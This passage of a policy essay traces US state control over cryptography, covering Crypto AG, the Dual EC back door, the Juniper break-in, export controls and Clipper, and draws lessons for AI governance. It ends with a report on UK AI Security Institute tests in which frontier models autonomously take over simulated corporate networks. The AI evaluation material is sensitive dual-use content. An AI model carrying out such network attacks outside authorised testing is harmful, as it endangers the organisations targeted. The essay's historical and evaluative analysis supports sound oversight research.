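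Researchers had submitted 25 papers to the NSA for review by 1982. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), which dates the start of the reviews to 1980, found that the NSA had asked for only a few changes and had apparently done no lasting harm to academic research. It also described the system as still in effect, but Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it had lasted about a decade and broken down as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

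The arrangement was mild because the NSA had little leverage. Researchers could publish, and the courts would probably have protected them. The agency had more influence over funding, since it reviewed some applications for government research grants, but it could not always tell which research would matter. It approved a grant to Ron Rivest of MIT, who used the money to help develop RSA, one of the most important public-key ciphers. According to the agency's internal history, Rivest's proposal was so general that reviewers "did not spot the threat".

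### Crypto AG

The state had much more control over Crypto AG. The company's founder, Boris Hagelin, had supplied the US Army with cipher machines during the war and later moved his business to Switzerland. In the 1950s he agreed not to sell his best machines to countries the United States wanted to spy on. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, bought the company for about $5.75 million and hid their ownership behind a foundation in Liechtenstein. Greg Miller of the *Washington Post* described the operation in *The Intelligence Coup of the Century* (2020), based on internal CIA and BND histories the newspaper obtained with the German broadcaster ZDF.

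More than 120 countries bought the company's machines. The NSA helped design ciphers that looked sound but that its own codebreakers could solve. Friendly governments got secure versions. The Soviet Union and China distrusted the company and never bought from it, so the operation gave its owners little direct access to their main adversaries' messages. But it let them read the messages of Iran, Libya, Argentina and many other countries.

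Owning the company removed the danger of a hold-up, because the agencies could appoint its managers and approve its designs, but some problems of loyalty remained. Most employees did not know who owned the firm, and some of its engineers noticed weaknesses and tried to fix them. The company dismissed one, Peter Frutiger, in 1977 after he had repaired machines in Syria. The two owners also disagreed about which countries to spy on, and the Germans were uneasy that the Americans were eager to include allies.

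In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman who knew nothing of the secret, and held him for nine months. The company paid $1 million for his release, and he then told reporters about his suspicions. Soon afterwards the BND withdrew and sold its share to the CIA, which continued the operation until 2018. Governments kept buying the machines even after the press reported Bühler's story, perhaps because replacing cipher equipment is expensive and the evidence was incomplete.

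The 2020 revelations led to an inquiry by the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee. In November 2020 the committee reported that Switzerland's own intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies owned the company and that it was exporting weakened machines. The service later benefited from this knowledge, but the Swiss cabinet learned only in 2019 that a secret intelligence operation had run for decades on the neutral country's territory. The committee found that Swiss law had allowed the service to cooperate with the foreign agencies, but it faulted the service for not informing ministers.

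Some of the people harmed by the exposure had played no part in the operation. The Swiss government suspended export licences for a successor company, whose new owner said he had known nothing of the CIA's role. The company announced large job cuts in 2020.

### From making equipment to approving it

The NSA had traditionally designed the government's secure communications equipment and brought in contractors near the end to build it. Landau argues that DES changed this by showing the agency that a private company could design a strong cipher. In 1984 the NSA began the Commercial COMSEC Endorsement Program (COMSEC means communications security). Under the program, a company proposed a device. If the agency thought it was sound and useful, the two signed an agreement and worked together to bring it to market. The company paid the development costs and took the risk that nobody would buy the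 device.

The best-known result was the STU-III, a secure telephone. The first model in the line, the STU-I, had cost $35,000, and the second took so long to set up calls that officials avoided using it. Four manufacturers built the STU-III, which came out in 1987 and sold in the hundreds of thousands. The NSA also got an early look at the security products that companies were developing, which was useful because it might later have to break them.

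The NSA also tried to use its approval as leverage over private users. By 1986 it had certified more than 400 products that used DES. It then announced that it would stop endorsing DES products after 1988 and would promote incompatible, classified designs. Banks, which had invested heavily in DES, faced the cost of replacing their equipment. A 1984 presidential directive had already given the NSA's director authority over the security of sensitive but unclassified government systems.

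Congress objected, and the Computer Security Act of 1987 made NIST, which renewed its approval of DES in 1988, responsible for standards for unclassified systems. But the act also directed NIST to draw on the NSA's technical advice, and NIST had few cryptographers. In 1989 the two agencies set up a working group with three members from each. NIST wanted a digital signature standard quickly, and the NSA did not want one based on RSA, because that would also have spread a strong cipher. After eighteen meetings in thirteen months, two NIST officials wrote, "We're not getting anywhere; these issues aren't technical, they're policy."

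NIST had the legal authority, but for several years the NSA had more influence because it had the knowledge. In 1993 the two agencies introduced the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed and which was meant to encrypt telephone calls while letting the government unlock them.

In 1997 NIST opened a competition to replace DES to anyone in the world. Outside cryptographers attacked the fifteen candidates in public. The NSA tested them too, but NIST ran the process. In 2001 NIST adopted a design by two Belgians as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). In 2003 the NSA allowed AES to protect classified information, provided that the agency had certified the product using it. The state could now rely on a cipher that foreigners had designed in the open, because it had the skill to test the cipher and the power to reject a bad product.

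By then the NSA had several reasons to buy commercial equipment. Defence budgets had shrunk after the Cold War, government designs took too long, and American forces needed to share secure equipment with temporary allies without revealing their best technology. A later programme, Commercial Solutions for Classified, combines two or more independent layers of protection. Data might pass through a hardware encryptor from one company and a software encryptor from another, each with different code and running on a different platform. An attacker has to defeat both, so a flaw that one company has missed or hidden does not expose the data unless the products share a weakness.

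Mike Jacobs, a former head of the NSA's defensive side, described the agency's position in an interview with Landau: "We owned the space; we don't own it anymore."

### Dual EC and the Juniper break-in

The NSA's public work on security standards depended on trust, and another part of the agency was prepared to exploit that trust. In 2006 NIST approved Dual EC, a method for generating random numbers. Encryption systems make keys from such numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can reconstruct the keys.

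Dual EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added together. The generator keeps a secret number s. At each step it computes sQ, the sum of s copies of Q, and releases most of that point's horizontal coordinate as random output. It then computes sP and uses that point's horizontal coordinate as the next secret number.

Someone who knows only P and Q cannot feasibly work out s from the output. But suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d such that P = dQ. The output omits only 16 bits of the coordinate, so an attacker can recover sQ by trying about 65,000 possibilities. Multiplying by d then gives

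d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP,

which reveals the generator's next secret number and therefore all its later output.

Dual EC was slow, and nobody had explained where the standard's P and Q came from. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out that its designers could have built in this back door. NIST did not withdraw Dual EC, and the security company RSA kept it as the default in a widely used software toolkit. In September 2013 newspapers published documents, leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that described an NSA programme to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems". NIST advised against using Dual EC, and RSA told its customers to stop using it. That December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that made Dual EC the default. RSA denied ever intending to weaken its products.

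The NSA has never confirmed that it knew d. Landau infers that it did, mainly from the unexplained points and the leaked documents, and this is by far the most likely explanation. She also notes that someone on the NSA's defensive side was the main author of a proposal that would have made the back door easier to use. That was damaging because the defensive side had been winning trust by supporting AES.

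In 2014 Landau could still write that only the NSA had the key to this back door. In December 2015 Juniper Networks, which made firewalls for companies and government agencies, announced that it had found unauthorised code in its products. Juniper had used Dual EC with its own Q. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016), by Stephen Checkoway and colleagues, showed that an intruder had replaced that Q with a different one in 2012. It seems almost certain that the intruder knew the d that went with the new Q and could therefore decrypt traffic that customers believed was private.

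The intruder only had to change one constant in a design that already allowed for a back door, and did not need to steal the NSA's secret number. Juniper took three years to notice the change. In 2021 Bloomberg reported that people involved in Juniper's investigation blamed hackers linked to the Chinese government.

### How far to trust the agencies' records

Much of this history depends on what intelligence agencies wrote down, released or lost. The NSA told the Church Committee that it had examined all its documents on SHAMROCK. In March 1976, months after the public hearing, it produced a file that a junior employee had been keeping, and the next month nine more documents turned up in the National Archives. They supplied most of what historians know about the approach to the companies in 1945. The companies could find no records of their agreements. According to the Church Committee (1975),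 they had decided at the outset not to keep any.

Similarly, the NSA told Senator Ron Wyden's staff in 2018 that it had written a report on the lessons of the Juniper break-in. By 2020, according to Wyden's office, the agency was saying it could not find the report.

The agencies' internal histories are more useful than their public statements. The National Security Agency's *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (1998) carries a notice that its conclusions are the author's and not necessarily the agency's. Thomas Johnson wrote it for readers with security clearances, who needed a flattering account less than the public did. The National Security Archive, a private research group, had requested the history's release, and its *National Security Agency Releases History of Cold War Intelligence Activities* (2008) praises the history's honesty about failures. Johnson even wrote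 that officials who ran the watch list of Americans seemed to understand that it was disreputable and possibly illegal.

But the NSA removed large parts before releasing it, including most of its codebreaking successes against the Soviet Union. An admission that embarrasses the agency, such as the attempt to get a 48-bit key, is therefore good evidence, but the absence of an episode proves little. The CIA's published histories need more caution because the agency has favoured its successes and withheld studies of its failures, as the intelligence historian Matthew Aid complains in the same release. The Crypto AG histories were leaked to the press, so no censor cut them, but their authors were proud of the operation and may have exaggerated its value.

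The best evidence is what outsiders can check without any agency's help. Anyone can compare the DES S-boxes with Coppersmith's design rules or work through the mathematics of Dual EC. The NSA's critics were right about the DES key, but mathematical analysis showed that they were wrong about the S-boxes.

The surviving record is also a biased sample, because historians know only about secret arrangements that somebody exposed, leaked or declassified. They cannot say how many others worked as planned and remain hidden.

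### What testing preserved and what exposure cost

When companies took over the design of ciphers and equipment, the US government kept considerable control by testing and certifying their products. It could set requirements, reject weak products and combine products from several suppliers so that it did not have to trust any one of them. It gave up exclusive use of the ciphers, because its opponents could use AES too. Landau describes how the NSA compensated by putting more effort into breaking into particular computers, where it could read messages before encryption or after decryption.

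This control depended on the state having experts who could find flaws that the supplier had missed, and NIST's years of frustration show that legal authority is of little use without them. It also depended on the product not changing after the test. Certified telephones and encryptors mostly stayed the same, but a certificate for a hosted model would be much weaker evidence of what the customer will be using a month later.

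Secret arrangements gave agencies more than testing did, sometimes for decades, but others suffered much of the harm from exposure. The telegraph companies faced the lawsuits, Bühler went to prison, and an intruder breached the privacy of Juniper's customers. An agency that does not suffer these harms has too little reason to avoid them. Exposure did have some consequences for the NSA. SHAMROCK led to a law that restricted the agency, and Yahoo and Microsoft moved to encrypt more of their traffic in 2013 after reports that the NSA had been tapping links between their data centres.

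Governments in this period were therefore in a weaker position than a simple contrast with 2026 suggests, especially on oversight. The NSA ran SHAMROCK for more than twenty years with almost no outside supervision, and Swiss ministers did not know what their own intelligence service knew. Governments were stronger technically, since for most of the period the NSA could judge a company's cipher at least as well as the company could.

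| Case | Who designed or supplied it | Who knew the weakness or secret | What the state could still do | Who could check | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK, 1945–75 | Telegraph companies supplied messages | A few officials and company managers | Search and decode the messages | Nobody outside until the Senate inquiry | Exposure, then the 1978 surveillance law |
| DES, 1977–2001 | IBM, with NSA advice | Everyone knew the key length; IBM and the NSA knew the secret attack | Test the cipher and influence the key | Academics, but without the design rules | A cheap machine broke it in 1998; AES replaced it |
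| Prepublication review, from about 1980 | University researchers | The authors and NSA reviewers | Ask for changes | Researchers, who could refuse | Faded away; accounts differ on when |
| Crypto AG, 1970–2018 | The company, with NSA help | The CIA, the BND and a few insiders | Read many customers' messages | Almost nobody before 2020 | Sale in 2018, exposure in 2020 |
| NSA commercial programmes, from 1984 | Private companies | The companies and NSA testers | Test, certify and reject products | The NSA, and the public for open ciphers | Grew into the normal way of buying |
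| Dual EC, 2006–15 | Probably the NSA | Probably the NSA; outsiders suspected from 2007 | Probably predict keys | Academics, who could show the risk but not prove intent | The 2013 leaks, then the Juniper discovery |

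## How the United States tried to control encryption, 1976 to 2000

The NSA's attempt to restrict cryptography research after 1976 ended in voluntary review. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2005) argue that officials, who could not stop people publishing ciphers, soon found it more effective to discourage companies from building strong ones into products. Officials first used export control, a legal requirement to get a licence before sending something to foreigners. In 1993 they added key escrow, a scheme in which someone keeps a copy of each encryption key so that the state can obtain it.

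Americans remained free to use any encryption they liked within the United States. According to Jarvis and Martin in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, the FBI argued in a classified 1992 report for banning encryption that the police could not read. But Diffie and Landau write that the government never seriously tried to get such a law through Congress.

### Export licences and the 40-bit limit

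American law treated encryption products as munitions. A company that wanted to sell one abroad had to apply to the State Department for a licence, naming the product and the final customer. Software companies that sold through resellers often did not know who their final customers were. The State Department took advice from the NSA, and approval could take weeks or months. It could refuse a licence even when the customer could easily buy an equivalent product from another country. The Commerce Department, which controlled civilian goods with military uses, took foreign supply into account and usually licensed whole categories of product.

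The export controls also weakened the products that Americans bought. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. If it made a stronger version for the home market, it had to pay for two products, make them work together and let foreign customers see that theirs was the weaker one. Many companies therefore sold the weak version to everyone. Diffie and Landau conclude that the government came to use the controls at least as much for this effect at home as for their effect abroad.

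In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department made a deal with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software. Products that used either of two approved ciphers could get quick export approval if their keys were no longer than 40 bits.

A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. Because each added bit doubles that number, a 56-bit key like that of DES takes

2⁵⁶ / 2⁴⁰ = 2¹⁶ = 65,536

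times as much work. In 1992 a personal computer could try every 40-bit key in a month or so. The same computer would have needed about 5,500 years for a 56-bit key.

The table uses the speed of the machine that broke DES in 1998. That machine could attack only DES, so the times for anything other than DES are illustrative.

| Key length | Place in American policy | Time to try every key |
|---:|---|---:|
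| 40 bits | Limit for quick export approval from 1992 | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | DES; exportable with a key-recovery plan from 1997, and without one from 1998 | 9 days |
| 64 bits | Limit proposed in 1995 for software with escrowed keys | 6.5 years |
| 80 bits | The Clipper chip's cipher | 430,000 years |
| 128 bits | What customers had come to expect by the late 1990s | 120 billion billion years |

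Encryption limited to 40-bit keys was too weak to protect a business plan, but it could still hamper the NSA if enough people used it. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record, which is too little time to try a trillion keys. The agency can record every encrypted message if few people use encryption, but it runs out of storage if many do.

### How the Clipper chip worked

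In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary telephone calls with DES. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls that officials feared criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps. The NSA hurriedly designed an alternative, the Clipper chip, and the government persuaded AT&T to adopt it by agreeing to buy many of the new devices, which cost over $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the DES models, and the White House announced Clipper on 16 April 1993.

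Each Clipper chip had a serial number and its own permanent secret, called a unit key. The government split a copy of the unit key into two shares. NIST held one and the Treasury Department held the other, so neither could unlock a call alone.

For each call, the two telephones agreed on a new 80-bit session key and used it to encrypt the conversation with Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher. The chip also sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. This held the chip's serial number (32 bits), the session key encrypted with the unit key (80 bits) and a checksum (16 bits), a short number calculated from other data so that a receiver can detect errors. The chip encrypted the whole block with a "family key" that all such chips shared.

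To listen to a call, the police would:

1. record the call and the block;
2. decrypt the block with the family key and read the serial number;
3. show their legal authority to NIST and the Treasury and obtain the two shares;
4. combine the shares with the ⊕ operation to get the unit key;
5. use the unit key to decrypt the session key, and the session key to decrypt the call.

The unit key would also have decrypted any other recorded call from the same chip, so the scheme relied on the police to decrypt only the calls they were authorized to hear.

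The NSA lent Matt Blaze, a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, a computer card containing a close relative of the Clipper chip. He wanted to know what would stop someone from using Skipjack without sending a genuine block. A receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid block. But it lacked the other chip's unit key, so it could not verify that the serial number and the encrypted session key were real. It could check only the 16-bit checksum.

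A random block therefore had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A user could have a chip test random blocks until it accepted one, after about 65,536 tries, and then send that block with the call. The receiving chip would accept it, but the police would find nothing useful inside, so the caller could use the NSA's strong cipher without giving the government access. Blaze wrote up the flaw in April 1994, and the *New York Times* soon reported it.

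Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History*, call this discovery Clipper's death blow. Jarvis and Martin doubt this, because none of their interviewees thought the discovery was decisive and the government was still promoting key escrow in 1997. Senator Patrick Leahy pointed out a more basic weakness at the time, which was that a sophisticated criminal could choose another kind of encryption.

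Only two of the 320 public comments that NIST received on Clipper were favourable, but the government adopted the standard in February 1994. AT&T was the only company to bring a full product to market. The Pentagon tried to help by specifying 750,000 encryption cards from the same family for its messaging system in 1995, according to the National Research Council. This did not persuade private buyers to follow.

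### Export licences in return for keys

The government next tried to make escrow attractive to software companies. In 1995 it proposed easing export rules for products with keys up to 64 bits if an approved outside body held copies of the keys. In July 1996 it renamed the idea "key recovery" and presented it as a service for businesses that might lose their keys.

That October Vice President Al Gore offered to let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to build key recovery into later ones. Each licence would last six months, and a company that made no progress could lose it. In November President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department. The licensing staff moved too, and the Justice Department gained a role in decisions, so exporters had reason to doubt that much would change.

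Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to develop key recovery, and more than fifty eventually belonged to it. Some may have joined mainly for the licences. Jim Bidzos, the head of RSA Data Security, was a member, but in September 1997 he wrote in the *New York Times* that key recovery was like giving the government the keys to people's personal and professional lives.

The plan also depended on other countries adopting it, since a foreign bank had little reason to buy encryption that the US government could unlock. In 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow, and the European Commission rejected it. Leading cryptographers warned that a key recovery system on the scale the police wanted would be less secure and far more complicated than ordinary encryption.

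In September 1998 the White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Policy* (1998) dropped the demand for key-recovery plans, eased exports of 56-bit products and allowed some industries to receive encryption of any strength. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had broken DES, a 56-bit cipher, two months earlier, so the main concession covered a cipher that was already out of date.

On 16 September 1999 the government announced a much larger change, which took effect on 14 January 2000. Companies could now export retail products with keys of any length to almost all customers. They first had to submit each product for one technical review, which the government was supposed to finish within 30 days. People who published free source code only had to notify the government. Many sales to foreign governments still needed a licence. So did exports of some equipment for protecting large communications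 networks, which Diffie and Landau identify as the main target of American interception. The government no longer tried to keep strong encryption from the public, but it kept some control over the sales that mattered most to the NSA.

### Bernstein and the right to publish code

Export rules written for equipment worked badly for software, which people could copy for free. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed, and it quickly spread abroad. The government investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without explanation. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that a computer could easily scan, and officials did not try to stop it.

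In 1994 the State Department allowed an engineer named Phil Karn to export a textbook containing encryption code but refused him permission to export a disk containing the same code. Karn sued, and a judge in Washington dismissed his case. Peter Junger, a law professor, also sued, because some of his students were foreign and teaching them his own encryption program might count as a "deemed export" even though they were in Ohio.

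Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, brought the most important case. The government restricted exports of encryption but not of hash functions, which people use to check that data has not changed. Bernstein thought the distinction silly and wrote a short program, Snuffle, that turned a hash function into a cipher. After trying for several years to get permission to publish it, he sued in 1995.

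In 1996 Judge Patel ruled that source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. When the government moved encryption licensing to the Commerce Department, she found the new rules "even less friendly to speech". An appeals court agreed with Bernstein in 1999 but withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could hear the case. The government then loosened its rules, and the courts treated the dispute as moot. The government thus avoided a Supreme Court ruling that might have ended its power to license encryption code.

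Opponents also won support from people who had seen classified information. Congress had asked the National Research Council to study encryption policy, and thirteen of the sixteen panel members received security clearances. The panel's 1996 report concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages, although critics of the government had expected the panel to side with it because so many members were former officials. The report opposed any ban on encryption within the United States and recommended gradually relaxing export controls without abolishing them.

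The panel also found that the public could debate encryption policy reasonably without classified information. Officials had often implied that outsiders would agree with them if they knew what the NSA knew, and this finding greatly weakened that argument.

### Why the controls fell

Jarvis and Martin think industry defeated key escrow. They approached 55 people involved in the dispute and interviewed 11, including former officials, company lobbyists and privacy campaigners. Most gave great weight to industry's warning that foreigners would not buy American products the American government could unlock. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the White House committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor".

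Industry's warning was plausible, but nobody knew how much business was at stake. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute predicted that export controls would cost American companies anywhere from $35 billion to $95 billion over five years. Stewart Baker, the NSA's former chief lawyer, told Jarvis and Martin that nobody had examined the companies' claim closely. The NSA could not effectively challenge it because nobody would have trusted the agency's market research.

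The interviews are limited as evidence because they took place in 2021, more than twenty years after the events, and many of the people interviewed had reputations to protect. Jarvis and Martin were also asking why the government dropped key escrow, a change they date to late 1997. The main export controls lasted two years longer and may have ended for other reasons.

Foreign supply made the controls less useful. A trade association counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones in 1993, and by 1999 more than 500 foreign companies made or sold encryption products. Free software had less effect at first. PGP was so hard to use that McConnell remembered it as "background noise". Diffie and Landau give more weight to open-source operating systems, whose code anyone may change. If Americans exported a version without encryption, foreign programmers could easily add it.

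The courts' influence is harder to assess. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, thought their rulings were the main reason key escrow ended. McConnell said the cases were never presented as important in the policy papers he sent to senior officials. But he co-chaired the committee only until 1997, so his account does not cover the appeals court's 1999 decision.

Pressure from Congress probably explains why the administration changed the encryption rules when it did. By 1999 a bill to end most of the controls had 258 sponsors in the House of Representatives and had passed five committees. The president had promised a veto, and the House would have needed 290 votes to override it if every member voted. By changing the rules itself, the administration satisfied most of the bill's supporters and kept the power to change the rules again.

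### Restricting a product the government needs

Diffie and Landau argue that the government needed good commercial encryption for its own use, an explanation that was not among the four Jarvis and Martin tested. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying ordinary software and hardware, but the export rules gave companies a reason to leave strong encryption out. The government could keep paying for special products, which was far too expensive, or relax the rules so that companies would improve the products they sold to everyone.

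The government's own report, *Preserving America's Privacy and Security in the Next Century* (Cohen, Reno and colleagues, 1999), supports this. It states that twenty years earlier the Defense Department had mostly used its own communications systems, on government-owned circuits. By 1999, 95 percent of the department's communications travelled over public circuits or used commercial software and hardware. The department had 2.1 million computers, and the report concluded that it "must use strong tools for encryption".

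In the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, made the same case. He said the Defense Department had written the first draft of the new policy because it felt the problem more intensely than anyone else. Hamre had a motive to say this, since a news agency had just reported that the White House had sacrificed national security to please the technology industry. But Route Fifty's *White House OKs export of some strong encryption* (1998) reports that he had already been saying since early 1998 that the department would require strong encryption.

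Dependence helps to explain why the national security agencies stopped resisting. Diffie and Landau note in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* that the NSA approved the new rules even though it knew they would make some foreign messages unreadable. But dependence does not explain the change by itself. The Pentagon had relied on commercial products for years while the controls stayed in place, and the controls might have lasted longer without pressure from industry and Congress.

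This is the weak threat from the bargaining example, in which punishing a firm also hurts the state. Washington could make strong encryption unprofitable by refusing export licences, but the more it succeeded, the worse the products it could buy for itself.

### GPS and the cost of a degraded signal

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a useful comparison because the government owned the technology. A GPS receiver calculates its position by measuring how long radio signals take to arrive from several satellites. The Pentagon feared that enemies would use the signals to guide weapons, so under a policy called Selective Availability it added small errors to the satellites' clocks and position data. Military receivers could remove the errors and were accurate to about 16 metres, while civilian receivers were accurate to about 100.

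*GPS and the Limits of Control* (Porteous and Kaplan, 2026) describes how the armed forces came to depend on civilian GPS receivers. During the 1991 Gulf War they had only 550 portable military receivers, so soldiers asked their parents to post them commercial ones, which they taped to their vehicles. By 1994 the armed forces were using tens of thousands of civilian receivers, even though the Pentagon had a policy of degrading the signal those receivers used.

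The policy also had a commercial cost. In a 1994 study, the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton estimated that sales of GPS receivers and systems over the following decade would total $42 billion with Selective Availability and $64 billion without it. Opponents could cite the $22 billion difference, although it was only a forecast.

Engineers had meanwhile found a way to correct the errors. A receiver at a precisely known location can compare its true position with the one GPS gives and broadcast the difference. Nearby receivers have almost the same error, so they can subtract it. In 1995 the Federal Aviation Administration awarded a $475 million contract for a nationwide network to remove the errors in this way, while another part of the government was still deliberately adding them.

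President Clinton ended Selective Availability in May 2000. By then the Pentagon had shown that it could jam GPS in a particular area, so it no longer needed to degrade the signal worldwide. The armed forces had depended on civilian receivers for nine years by that point, which suggests that such dependence weakens a control slowly unless the government also has a substitute for the control. The government was less prepared to replace its controls on encryption. Hamre told reporters in 1999 that the intelligence agencies would have to develop new tools and that these would be expensive.

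Porteous and Kaplan compare Selective Availability with the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model, which send some questions to a weaker model. Both leave the full capability in place but give most users a degraded version, which gives people a reason to look for ways around the restriction. The military encrypted its own GPS signal, and outsiders found the encryption much harder to get around. For the long term, Porteous and Kaplan therefore favour refusing service to identified dangerous users over limiting everyone.

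### How far encryption is a precedent for AI

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and calls encryption a "cautionary tale". The controls very likely slowed the spread of encryption around the world, but determined users, probably including those who worried the government most, could still get it. American companies lost sales, and many people stopped trusting the NSA.

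The controls also left lasting security flaws. To comply with export rules meant to help American intelligence, engineers built deliberately weak "export-grade" options into internet software, and some of these remained after the rules ended. In 2015, fifteen years later, researchers showed that attackers could force some browsers and websites to use the old weak keys, which by then took only hours to break.

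Vermeer draws two lessons for AI. Governments should be wary of relying on control over software or model weights, because copies spread easily. They should also avoid policies that set national security against the economy, since a strong technology industry is part of national security.

The first lesson applies well to open-weight models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, a government cannot recall them, just as it could not recall PGP. The same is true of weights that someone steals and publishes.

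It applies less well to hosted models. Foreign customers have no copy of the model, so the developer can cut them off within hours of a government order, as Washington's order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed. Bernstein's argument may also help such a developer less, because he wanted to publish his source code, while the developer keeps its weights secret. A court could still find that some of the model's output is protected speech.

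Frontier AI also differs from encryption in the hardware it needs. Encryption is the only one of Vermeer's four technologies that he lists as having no physical assets a government could control. Anyone with a personal computer could write and run a cipher. Training a frontier model requires large numbers of specialised chips, and the United States already restricts their export. This gives governments some control over who can build the next model, but less over who uses weights that are already public, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Vermeer warns that even control over training would fail if people could one day build dangerous models on ordinary computers.

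The government depends more on commercial products than it did in the 1990s, but that dependence may now do less to restrain export controls. Companies in the 1990s did not want to make one product for Americans and another for foreigners, so limits on exports weakened the products the Pentagon could buy. An AI developer can vary the safeguards on a single model, so the government could restrict foreign customers and keep the full version for itself. The government would still be worse off if the lost sales left the developer with less money to train its next model.

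## What tests show about the abilities of firms and of states

A government that relies on a commercial model needs to know how good the model is at security work and how well its own people could manage without it. Public evidence about the models is now plentiful, much of it from governments' own testers, but there is very little about what the NSA or GCHQ can do.

### Hacking challenges and simulated networks

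The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before and after release, has measured their hacking ability since 2023. Its simplest tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in one system to retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI grades the challenges by the experience a person would need. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert challenge. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

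A real attack on a company takes many steps, and a model that can do each one separately may still fail to complete the whole attack. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attacker starts with a foothold and must complete 32 steps to take over the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

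Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a second network that includes industrial control equipment. The AI Security Institute later received a newer version of the model, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. Two later models, Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, came close to completing it on average (The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*).

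The newer version of Mythos Preview may have done better on The Last Ones partly by luck, because ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If the attempts are independent, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between about 7 and 65 percent, and six in ten with a rate between about 26 and 88 percent. Luck is a poor explanation for the larger change, which is that several models can now finish a network that none could finish before April 2026.

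AISI also estimates how long a task a model can handle. It works out how long each of a set of hacking tasks would take a human expert, then finds the length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or almost tripling each year. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year.

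Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted, but the tests were too easy to show how much better. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. The completion times for experts are also rough, because AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest.

### Zero Energy

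The Last Ones and Cooling Tower were easy targets. AISI had planted a route through each, nobody was defending them, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It follows many standard defensive practices and has no planted route. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, reviewed the design.

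On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the Zero Energy network in all 12 completed runs and its GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. With 12 successes in 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate is unlikely to be below about 78 percent. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

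| Simulated network | Model | Attempts that finished the attack |
|---|---|---:|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
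| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

On Zero Energy, both successful models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools. AISI had not previously seen models do original security research in its simulated networks.

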